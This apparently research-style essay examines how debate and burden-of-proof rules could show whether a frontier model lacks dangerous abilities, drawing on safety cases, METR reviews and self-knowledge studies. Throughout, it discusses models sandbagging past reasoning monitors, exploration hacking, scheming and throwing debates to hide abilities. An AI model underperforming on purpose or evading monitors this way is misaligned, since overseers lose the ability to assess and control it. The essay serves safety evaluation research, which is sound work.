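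Exact imitation may be difficult in practice. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models tried to sandbag without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning. Even when the models knew about the monitor, only 16–36% of the attempts that lowered their scores got past it. A stronger model might do better, and Mahran's result does not depend on how good models are now. But the result applies only to a model that the assessors leave unchanged. Fine-tuning creates a different model, which may no longer hide the abilities that the original hid.

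A debater that understood the worked solutions could point out flawed reasoning to a judge who had noticed only the final answer, but Mahran's theorems do not model debate. Mahran also proves that adding an observer helps only if it can distinguish inputs that the existing observers cannot. By the same logic, a debater that misses the same things as the assessors would help them learn little more about the model.

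### When failures do support an inability claim

Failed attempts to elicit an ability can still be evidence that a model lacks it, even if a theorem shows that testing cannot guarantee this. Sometimes one argument can also show that a model lacks an ability however it is used. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that cannot process audio. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude this without trying any prompts. There seems to be no comparable argument that a current language model could not plan an attack on a network.

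*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that inability arguments can be strong if the model is so far from being dangerous that later improvements in tools and prompting would not close the gap. It rates them as weak for highly capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous ability, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit. AISI's template for inability arguments combines test results with an explanation of why the tests were sufficient, including evidence that the assessors took precautions against sandbagging. AISI considers this a good argument for systems of low enough ability, but thinks confidence should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

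Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse. To show that criminals could not use a model for harm, assessors only need to be better than the criminals at getting dangerous performance out of it, and do not need to find the limit of its abilities. They may be better if they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training while the public has only monitored access. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters, and a well-funded state might outdo them anyway. This reasoning does not help with a model that might act harmfully on its own, since the model may be better at using its abilities than the assessors are at eliciting them.

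### Arguing about how hard anyone looked

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the elicitation is more likely to reveal that ability. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability, and that the assessors' elicitation would reveal the ability 80% of the time if it were there. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability, and the assessors miss it in 60 of them. The other 700 lack the ability and also fail. Of the 760 models that fail, 60 have the ability, so the judge should lower the probability from 30% to 7.9% after a failure. If the elicitation would reveal the ability only half the time, 150 of the 850 models that fail have it, and the judge should lower the probability only to 17.6%.

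The conclusion also depends on how likely the judge thought the ability was before the test. If the previous model almost passed, the judge might start at 60%, and the same failure with the better elicitation would lower that to 23%. If the model is far weaker than any that has passed, the judge might start at 2% and end at 0.4%. This is one reason to trust inability arguments more for weak models, as AISI does.

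Further testing helps to the extent that it can find what earlier testing missed. If the probability that the model has the ability again starts at 30%, it falls to 7.9% after the first round fails to reveal the ability. A second failure would lower it to 1.7% if that round independently had an 80% chance of revealing the ability. If the second round used the same approach and had the same blind spots, the probability would stay at 7.9%, however many times the assessors repeated it.

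A debate over whether a model lacks an ability is largely a debate over how good the elicitation was. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the main assumptions that developers should have to defend. These are that assessors have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy task also cannot do the real one, even by a different method, and that the elicitation was adequate.

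The debater defending the inability claim might argue that the assessors tried many different methods, and that these had brought out similar abilities in other models. The opponent might reply that the assessors ended each run when the agent gave up, and cite the improvement that Kang and colleagues found. The judge would then have to estimate how much the early stop mattered for a different model and task. If there is time, the opponent could run the test again without the early stop. A success would give the opponent an example of the model using the ability, instead of only a criticism of the elicitation, while a failure would strengthen the inability claim.

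This exchange can continue for as long as the judge allows, because there is always another prompt or training method to suggest. A dishonest debater can attack a true claim of inability by naming methods that weren't tried, without showing that any of them would have changed the result. A judge who accepts every such objection will never conclude that a model is safe, but dismissing them all will sometimes mean missing a method that works. Making a separate claim about each elicitation method could make the dispute easier to follow, although small errors in several of those claims might together overturn the conclusion.

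### Abilities that nobody can demonstrate

The debater arguing that a model has an ability has the advantage only when it can produce an example of the model using that ability. If the claim is that a model helps an amateur build a bioweapon, both debaters can cite only proxy tasks, and even if the model succeeds at those, they may still disagree about whether it would help with the weapon itself. It is also hard to demonstrate what a foreign government could achieve with a stolen model if the demonstration would take more computing power and expertise than the assessors have.

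A model may show only part of a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that is partly competent at several components of a dangerous task and might learn the rest from information in its prompt. One debater could argue that the missing skills are easy to supply, and the other that they are the hardest part. Neither can show the judge a recording of the model completing the whole task. If neither argument convinces the judge, the outcome depends on which verdict is the default.

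## Who must prove what, and what the judge concludes when nobody has

People use "burden of proof" for two duties that lawyers distinguish. The party with the burden of production must put evidence in front of the judge, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge remains unconvinced. Different parties can have these burdens. In a debate about a dangerous ability, an outside critic might have to persuade the judge, while only the developer has the model and the test records.

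The default verdict is what the judge concludes when neither side has proved its claim. In a criminal trial, the burden of persuasion determines the default, so the court acquits the defendant if the prosecutor fails to convince it. A debate can require proof from both sides, and then somebody has to choose the default separately. Suppose the judge concludes that a model has an ability only if the probability that it does is at least 90%, and that it lacks the ability only if that probability is at most 5%. In the earlier example, a failed test with mediocre elicitation left a 17.6% chance that the model had the ability. That falls between the two thresholds, so neither side has met its burden, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the model.

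### What each debater has to do

The model either has the ability or lacks it, and a debater argues either "can" or "cannot", which gives four positions. The surest way to prove "can" is with a concrete demonstration, such as a set of recorded successful runs, known in complexity theory as a witness.

| Does the model have the ability? | Debater | To win if the default is "cannot" | To win if the default is "can" |
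|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Honest, argues "can" | Produce a witness or equally strong evidence | Show a serious gap in the search for the ability |
| Yes | Dishonest, argues "cannot" | Keep the judge doubtful, which is easy if nobody has a witness | Pass off a poor search as a thorough one |
| No | Honest, argues "cannot" | Expose any false witness | Show that the search was thorough |
| No | Dishonest, argues "can" | Pass off a false witness, such as a memorised solution | Keep the judge doubtful, for instance by naming methods nobody tried |

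If the judge's default is "cannot", the honest debater can lose when the model has the ability, because nobody found the prompt that brings it out. False alarms should be rare, since the judge can ask for a claimed success to be repeated on an exercise the model has not seen. A default of "can" makes missed dangers rarer, but a dishonest debater may still hide one by making a poor search look thorough, if its opponent cannot find the gap. The honest debater can also lose under this default when the model lacks the ability, because there are always more untried methods to rule out.

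Dividing the burden of production would help an honest debater arguing "cannot". That debater would first have to describe the search, including the methods, the number of attempts and the precautions against sandbagging. An opponent who then named an untried method would have to give some reason to expect it to work. The improvement Kang and colleagues got by making agents continue after giving up would count as a reason, but "some other prompt might work" would not. The debater arguing "cannot" would bear the burden of persuasion throughout. Requiring a reason would sometimes silence an honest opponent who suspects a gap in the search but has no evidence yet, which seems most likely with a model that behaves unlike its predecessors.

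### The default inside "the more convincing side wins"

The simplest rule names no default. The judge reads both sides and picks the more convincing one, which seems to favour neither answer.

Suppose one model can complete the 30-step attack, but only with an unusual prompt that neither the assessors nor the debaters have found, and another model cannot complete it at all. Both have the same record of several hundred failed attempts. If the debaters make the same arguments about both models, the judge has no basis for different verdicts. The debater arguing "cannot" can cite the failures, while its opponent can cite only methods that nobody tried. Most judges would probably find the failures more convincing and clear both models. They would then be treating an undiscovered ability as absent, just as if the rules had made "cannot" the default.

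This can happen even if the judge weighs the evidence perfectly. In the earlier example, where the judge started at 30%, 60 of the 760 models that failed the test had the ability, so the judge would correctly give each a 7.9% chance of having it. A judge who picks the likelier answer would clear all 760, including the 60 dangerous ones. That is sensible only if missing a dangerous model does no more harm than a false alarm.

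### How likely an ability has to be

Let p be the probability, after the debate, that the model has the ability. L_false is the loss from treating a harmless model as capable, such as delay and the cost of unnecessary safeguards. L_miss is the loss from treating a capable model as harmless. The expected losses are:

- Treat the model as capable: (1 − p) × L_false
- Treat the model as incapable: p × L_miss

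Treating the model as capable costs less on average when (1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should treat a model as capable when the chance that it has the ability is above 1/21, or 4.8%. A model with a 7.9% chance is above that threshold, so the developer should treat it as capable even though it probably is not. Treating all 760 models as capable would cause 700 false alarms, while clearing them all would miss 60 dangers, which is as bad as 1,200 false alarms.

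The threshold also determines how good the elicitation has to be. The last column below gives the share of real abilities that elicitation must reveal for a negative result to lower the probability from 30% to the threshold.

| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Treat as capable above | Share of real abilities the elicitation must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | No test needed |
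| 5 times | 16.7% | 53% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 88% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 98% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.8% |

If the judge starts at 60% instead, the elicitation would have to reveal 97% of real abilities at a cost ratio of 20. If the judge starts at 2%, the probability is already below the threshold before anyone tests the model. Debaters would therefore have good reason to argue about the starting probability as well as the tests.

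The developer can also test again. A second round that independently had an 80% chance of revealing the ability would expose 48 of the 60 dangerous models. Clearing the remaining 712 would miss 12 dangers, which is as bad as 240 false alarms, while restricting every model would cause 700. The second round therefore reduces the harm by about 0.6 of a false alarm per model, and is worthwhile if running it is a smaller burden than that. "Not proved, test again" can therefore be a better default than either answer, provided the developer keeps treating the model as capable in the meantime.

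Treating a model as capable often means releasing it with stronger safeguards, which makes a false alarm less harmful and lowers the threshold. The developers that strengthened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous abilities were in effect using "can" as the default. A developer choosing its own threshold may still set it too high, because it would bear much of the harm from a delayed release, while most of the victims of an attack would be other people.

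### Whether developers should have to show that a model is safe

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the records and the staff who know how to get the best performance out of it. They also profit from a release. If outside evaluators have to find a danger before anyone holds a model back, a developer benefits from giving them little time or poor access. Having to show that the model is safe would instead give the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

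Requiring literal proof of safety, though, could amount to a ban, because nobody knows what would prove that a general-purpose model is safe. Requiring strong evidence is more realistic, but somebody has to decide how strong it must be. Presuming danger can also do harm. A regulator that rejects a safe and effective medicine leaves patients untreated, and withholding a useful model from doctors or security teams could do similar harm. If the rules bind only careful developers, less careful ones may release equally capable models first.

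Aviation regulators face less of this conflict because an unnecessary precaution on an aircraft mostly costs money. Part of the dispute is therefore about L_false, and whether restricting a harmless AI model is more like delaying a medicine or overbuilding an aircraft. A high L_false is a reason to raise the threshold, but not to make outsiders produce the evidence.

If regulators accept only tests of behaviour as evidence, developers will concentrate on passing them. But it may be easier to train a model that does not deceive than to catch a finished model deceiving. In that case, an argument about how the developer trained the model might be better evidence, and a sensible rule would allow it.

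Developers also have to decide what happens if they cannot show that a model is safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic gave up a default verdict it had set in advance, and failing to show that a model is safe no longer obliges the company to slow down or stop.

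### How safety cases assign the burden

A safety case puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues (2024), distinguishes four arguments the developer might make: that the system is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. If the inability argument fails, the developer has to rely on one of the others, and the working assumption becomes that the system may have the ability.

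Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what an inability argument might look like for cyberattacks. Such an argument claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as security exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The tests have to show that the model would not make the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

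The developer must also defend the assumptions that connect these steps, as in *Declare and Justify*. Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why the evidence may not support a claim. An opponent with a good defeater can defeat the inability argument without producing a witness.

To keep the number of scenarios manageable, Goemans and colleagues start with those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. A debater could fairly challenge this, because AI models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard.

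Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. In practice, the developer has to show before release that the model cannot help with known kinds of attack, but until monitoring finds a new kind, the default is to presume that the model cannot invent one. That presumption is riskier if the developer publishes the model's parameters, since it cannot take them back. Goemans and colleagues say that such a release may require more foresight.

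They leave the acceptable level of risk to others, because it depends on value judgments and on the model's benefits. They also prefer to describe that level in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for advanced AI. The 4.8% threshold is therefore most useful for checking whether a default makes sense given how bad someone says the errors would be.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's inability case

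Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To do so, they claimed, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings. If H means that the model can cause the harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness, the argument is:

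- H → (S ∧ A)
- ¬S ∨ ¬A
- Therefore ¬H

It would be enough for the model to lack one of the two abilities. The DeepMind researchers used threat modelling and earlier literature to support the first line of argument, and proxy tasks to support the second.

The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) acted much like an opposing debater. To counter the confirmation bias of people reviewing their own work, the six-person team spent about four person-months trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Two members went through every element of the argument. Each took one branch, criticised the other's work and attached defeaters to the elements in doubt.

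The team found the first line of the argument poorly supported. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues cite as counterexamples two software failures that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

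CrowdStrike is the stronger of the two examples. Barrett and colleagues define severe economic harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both were accidents, so they do not show how easily a saboteur could cause a similar failure. But they do show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage.

The second line depends on how much the proxy tasks reveal. The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave no numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A judge applying a 4.8% threshold would have the same trouble.

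They also objected that DeepMind had tested the model largely in isolation. In their own diagram of a deployed system, the model is one of 11 components, which also include memory, tools and monitors. Memory and tools might supply some of the awareness or stealth that the model lacks. An inability claim can also go out of date quickly, because the developer keeps working to improve the model's planning and awareness of context, which make it more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

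They criticised DeepMind, among other things, for not proving the absence of sandbagging. If Mahran is right, behavioural tests alone could not prove this for a model that the assessors leave unchanged. Requiring such proof from behavioural tests would fix the debate's outcome in advance, so a judge who wants the evidence to matter has to accept something short of proof or ask for another kind of evidence.

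DeepMind and the reviewers also seem to have used different defaults. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument but expected the conclusion to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody can accept the remaining risk while such objections are unanswered. The two groups could therefore agree about every test result and still reach different verdicts. The review gives good reason to think the argument did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, but the reviewers did not show that it could. They judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make one. They also said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

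They add that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. A judge in a debate could likewise refuse to hear an inability claim until the developer has defined the system and the harm.

### Low risk without proof

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an assessor can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the low rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards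 or alignment training would prevent harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic would win this exchange if the judge had to pick the likelier answer, but would lose if it had to show that its methods could rule out misalignment. The judge should therefore give a probability and say separately whether each side met its burden of proof, because naming only a winner would hide this difference.

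The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside debater with only the public version could not have made the same argument. Such a debater needs either access to the withheld evidence or a rule that counts its absence against the developer.

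METR also separates the conclusion from the support for it in its other reviews of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorsed the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That plausibility is enough to trigger precautions if the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, but not if someone else has to show that it is above.

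Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve, and they offer no reassurance if a model is hiding what it can do. The judge could learn whether a model is hiding abilities only from a debater that knows and is willing to say.

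## Whether the debaters know what the model can do and will say it

A debater can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by producing a witness, but only if it can find one and is willing to show it to the judge. How likely it is to do both depends on which AI systems take part.

### Who could take part in the debate

The developer could have two copies of the assessed model argue against each other. The copies are equally strong, and the one arguing "can" could look for a witness by attempting the task. But if the model would prefer that nobody discover the ability, both copies have the same reason to hide it.

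Two older, weaker models could argue about the assessed model instead. They would not need to be able to attack a network, because they could test the assessed model and show the judge a recording of the test. They would also have no obvious reason to protect it. However, they may not think of a prompt that gets the assessed model to show the ability, and it could hold back when they test it.

The developer could also have the assessed model debate a weaker critic, and then it matters which side each one argues. If the critic argues "can", it has to find the witness, while the assessed model may know more and wins by revealing nothing. If the assessed model argues "can", the rules reward it for demonstrating the ability, but it can hide the ability by losing on purpose.

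The debater arguing "cannot" would lose the debate by producing a witness, so it always has a reason to withhold one. The table therefore covers only the debater arguing "can".

| Debater arguing "can" | Opponent | Could it find a witness? | Does it have a reason to withhold one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the assessed model | Another copy | Yes, by attempting the task | Yes, if the model wants to hide the ability |
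| Weaker model | Another weaker model | Perhaps, by testing the assessed model | No obvious reason |
| Weaker critic | Assessed model | Perhaps, by testing the assessed model | No obvious reason |
| Assessed model | Weaker critic | Yes, by attempting the task | Yes, if hiding the ability matters more to it than winning |

Copies of one model may also agree too readily. When Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, they required each to argue in line with a general stance on the topic. They thought that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. A copy assigned to argue that the model can do a task might likewise concede if it believes the model cannot.

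### Whether models can predict their own success

The assessed model would be an especially valuable debater if it knew things about its abilities that outsiders could not find out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models attempted the tasks separately, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the results.

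Every model was overconfident, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimated chance of success to a task it can solve than to one it cannot. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC.

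Some models learned more from failure than others. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each task. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and made more money, mostly because they became more cautious. They improved only slightly at telling which tasks they could do.

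In both experiments, the researchers switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a short task while estimating its chances. They then tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks, asking for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in later models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model wrote a fix, and another copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% when 35% of the fixes worked, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% worked.

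In a debate about dangerous abilities, overconfidence is probably the safer error. An overconfident debater claims abilities that the model lacks, and the judge can ask for a demonstration. Underconfidence could leave a real ability undiscovered, but Kaddour and colleagues found it less often. Across all their methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while 11% of estimates for successful tasks gave less than 30%. Still, the agents that Kang and colleagues tested on hacking tasks sometimes achieved steps they had declared impossible.

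A copy may also notice more if its job is to find faults. One fix in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment was supposed to make a library's search results include an extra identifier, but it failed. A copy that reviewed the fix in the ordinary way had given it an 85% chance of working. A copy told to look for problems noticed that a later step would leave the identifier out, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

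On average, this instruction lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 percentage points for failed fixes and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. An opposing copy might therefore add information to a debate, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the fix worked, so looking for faults made it less overconfident without helping it tell good fixes from bad ones.

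Poor self-knowledge could help assessors catch a sandbagging model. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model can hit a chosen low score only if it knows which questions it could answer. They expect current models to score well below their target, probably by enough for assessors to notice. They also suggest repeating their experiments on tasks that test for dangerous abilities, where self-knowledge might be better or worse than on ordinary coding tasks.

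### Knowledge of itself or of AI models in general

A model could predict its own results fairly well without special access to itself, just by knowing what AI models tend to find hard. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this with nine evaluations and twelve model configurations from six developers. Most of the evaluations measured behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, but one measured capability across different subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They calculated how well each set of predictions correlated with what the model did.

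| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation, all evaluations | Correlation, capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
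| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and looking up other models' results worked much better than either. The most advanced models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. The difference in correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so the advanced models' self-reports could still be modestly more accurate.

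The models largely found the same subjects hard, so there was little for a model to know about its own capability that wasn't also true of the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of variation that is specific to one model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This share was about 4% for capability but far higher for some behaviours, up to about 97%. Weak self-reports on those behaviours are therefore stronger evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

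Asking models about "you" also biased their answers. They reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. On the capability evaluation, where a high score is flattering, they gave themselves higher scores. An ability to attack networks is both impressive and harmful, so it is hard to guess whether this bias would raise or lower the scores models give themselves for it.

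Other models' results may be least useful when a new model can do something that none of its predecessors could. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or a different model's activity on the same question. The model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. An attack on a network requires both recall and reasoning, so it is unclear which result is the better guide. The main experiments also used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

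### Why some experiments do find privileged access

Earlier research had suggested that models can have information about themselves that others cannot learn from their behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own responses, such as whether a number they gave would be even or the second character of their answer. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's responses correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

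The researchers also trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about itself. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with only 21.7%, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

This advantage was limited to short, simple responses. Models could not usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its response internally and then report the feature it was asked about, which would not work for a long response.

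These experiments measure different things, so their results can all be right:

- Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a feature of one short response better than another model can.
- Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its success at a task. They did not ask other models to predict it too, so their results do not show whether the knowledge was privileged.
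- Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can predict its average behaviour across many situations, and whether asking about itself helps.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report something it computes while producing one answer, but that no single computation contains its success rate over many attempts. Whether a model can complete a 30-step attack in 10% of attempts depends on such a rate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves as mixed.

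Models may have some self-knowledge that they do not report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models notice when researchers insert a concept into their internal activity. Gemma 3 27B reported the insertion 10.8% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, the rate rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Noticing an inserted concept is very different from knowing whether it can hack a network, but the result suggests that what a model reports about itself may also depend on how the report is elicited.

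In a debate, a good record of test results may be more useful than a model's self-knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer questions correctly, without seeing its answers. The two models did about equally well. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on the past results of eight models, predicted Llama's correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than Llama's own confidence did, though in this comparison the smaller model could see Llama's answers.

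This makes two weaker debaters look more promising, provided they have the test records. But when Llama and Qwen could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, and the researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. Weaker debaters might therefore predict failures well and still mistake a working attack plan for nonsense. The best reason to include the assessed model may be its skill at the task rather than its self-knowledge.

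### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

Even a debater that knows the truth may have to argue against it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the debater less convincing. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

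All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. If this carried over to ability claims, a model that knew it could attack a network would be less convincing when it argued that it could not. However, when a different AI judge compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. A judge who looks for well-made arguments might therefore favour the debater arguing against its own beliefs.

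Sincerity may also explain less of the persuasive advantage than it seems to. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating. The researchers infer that the judge's prior views mattered a lot. If the debaters tended to share those views, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed because the judge already agreed. The questions had no established right answers, so the experiment could not show whether true claims win.

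When the models could choose a side and knew the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often chose the judge's side. If a developer lets debaters choose their answers, both might argue that the stronger model cannot do the dangerous task because the judge seems to expect that answer. Assigning sides prevents this, but the debater assigned to argue that the model can do the task might still not try its hardest.

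### A guarantee that assumes full effort

Buhl and colleagues face this problem in their safety case, which concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the agent to be honest by having it play both sides of debates. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
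2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use because the developer keeps training the agent.
4. The agent would need more wrong answers than this to cause unacceptable harm.

The first step can fail if a debater avoids a winning argument to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Their guarantee holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training, and they describe the lack of a reliable way to ensure this as a major gap in their argument.

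The gap is worse for an ability assessment, because the assessors are partly trying to find out whether the model is underperforming. If it fails a hacking test, they need to know whether it is unable to pass or is holding back. They could have two copies of the model debate this, but a verdict of "unable" would be trustworthy only if the copies were not also holding back in the debate. To accept that verdict, the assessors would have to assume something close to what the debate is supposed to prove.

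The circularity affects only claims that the model lacks an ability, since the judge can check a demonstration of an ability without trusting anyone's motives. A model might also fail to show an ability it has in tests and still argue honestly about it, for instance if someone trained it to fail a certain kind of task but not to deceive. If two weaker models debate instead, the assumption of full effort applies to older models that the developer knows better, although the assessed model could still underperform when the debaters test it.

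### Whether opposing rewards are enough

Since only one side can win, the copy arguing "can" should have a reason to reveal the ability, but only if the model cares more about winning than about the verdict. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a debater and losing 0, and the model also values the verdict "cannot" at v, perhaps because it would avoid restrictions. The copy arguing "can" gets 1 if it wins and v if it loses, so it should lose on purpose if v is greater than 1. Together, the two copies get 1 from a verdict of "can" and 1 + 2v from "cannot", so their interests are no longer completely opposed.

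Training can overcome such a preference if the model sometimes acts against it, but it can't reinforce an argument the model never makes. A copy that makes the winning argument in one debate out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of making it at least once in 3,000 debates, and each time it does, the reward makes it more likely to do so again.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that opposing rewards can work. The researchers trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. With no critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy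 peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer.

In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model to be misaligned at the start of training. Training still improved its accuracy, more so with debate than without. This is encouraging, but a model that follows a bad prompt is probably easier to correct than one that consistently avoids certain arguments to protect its own goals.

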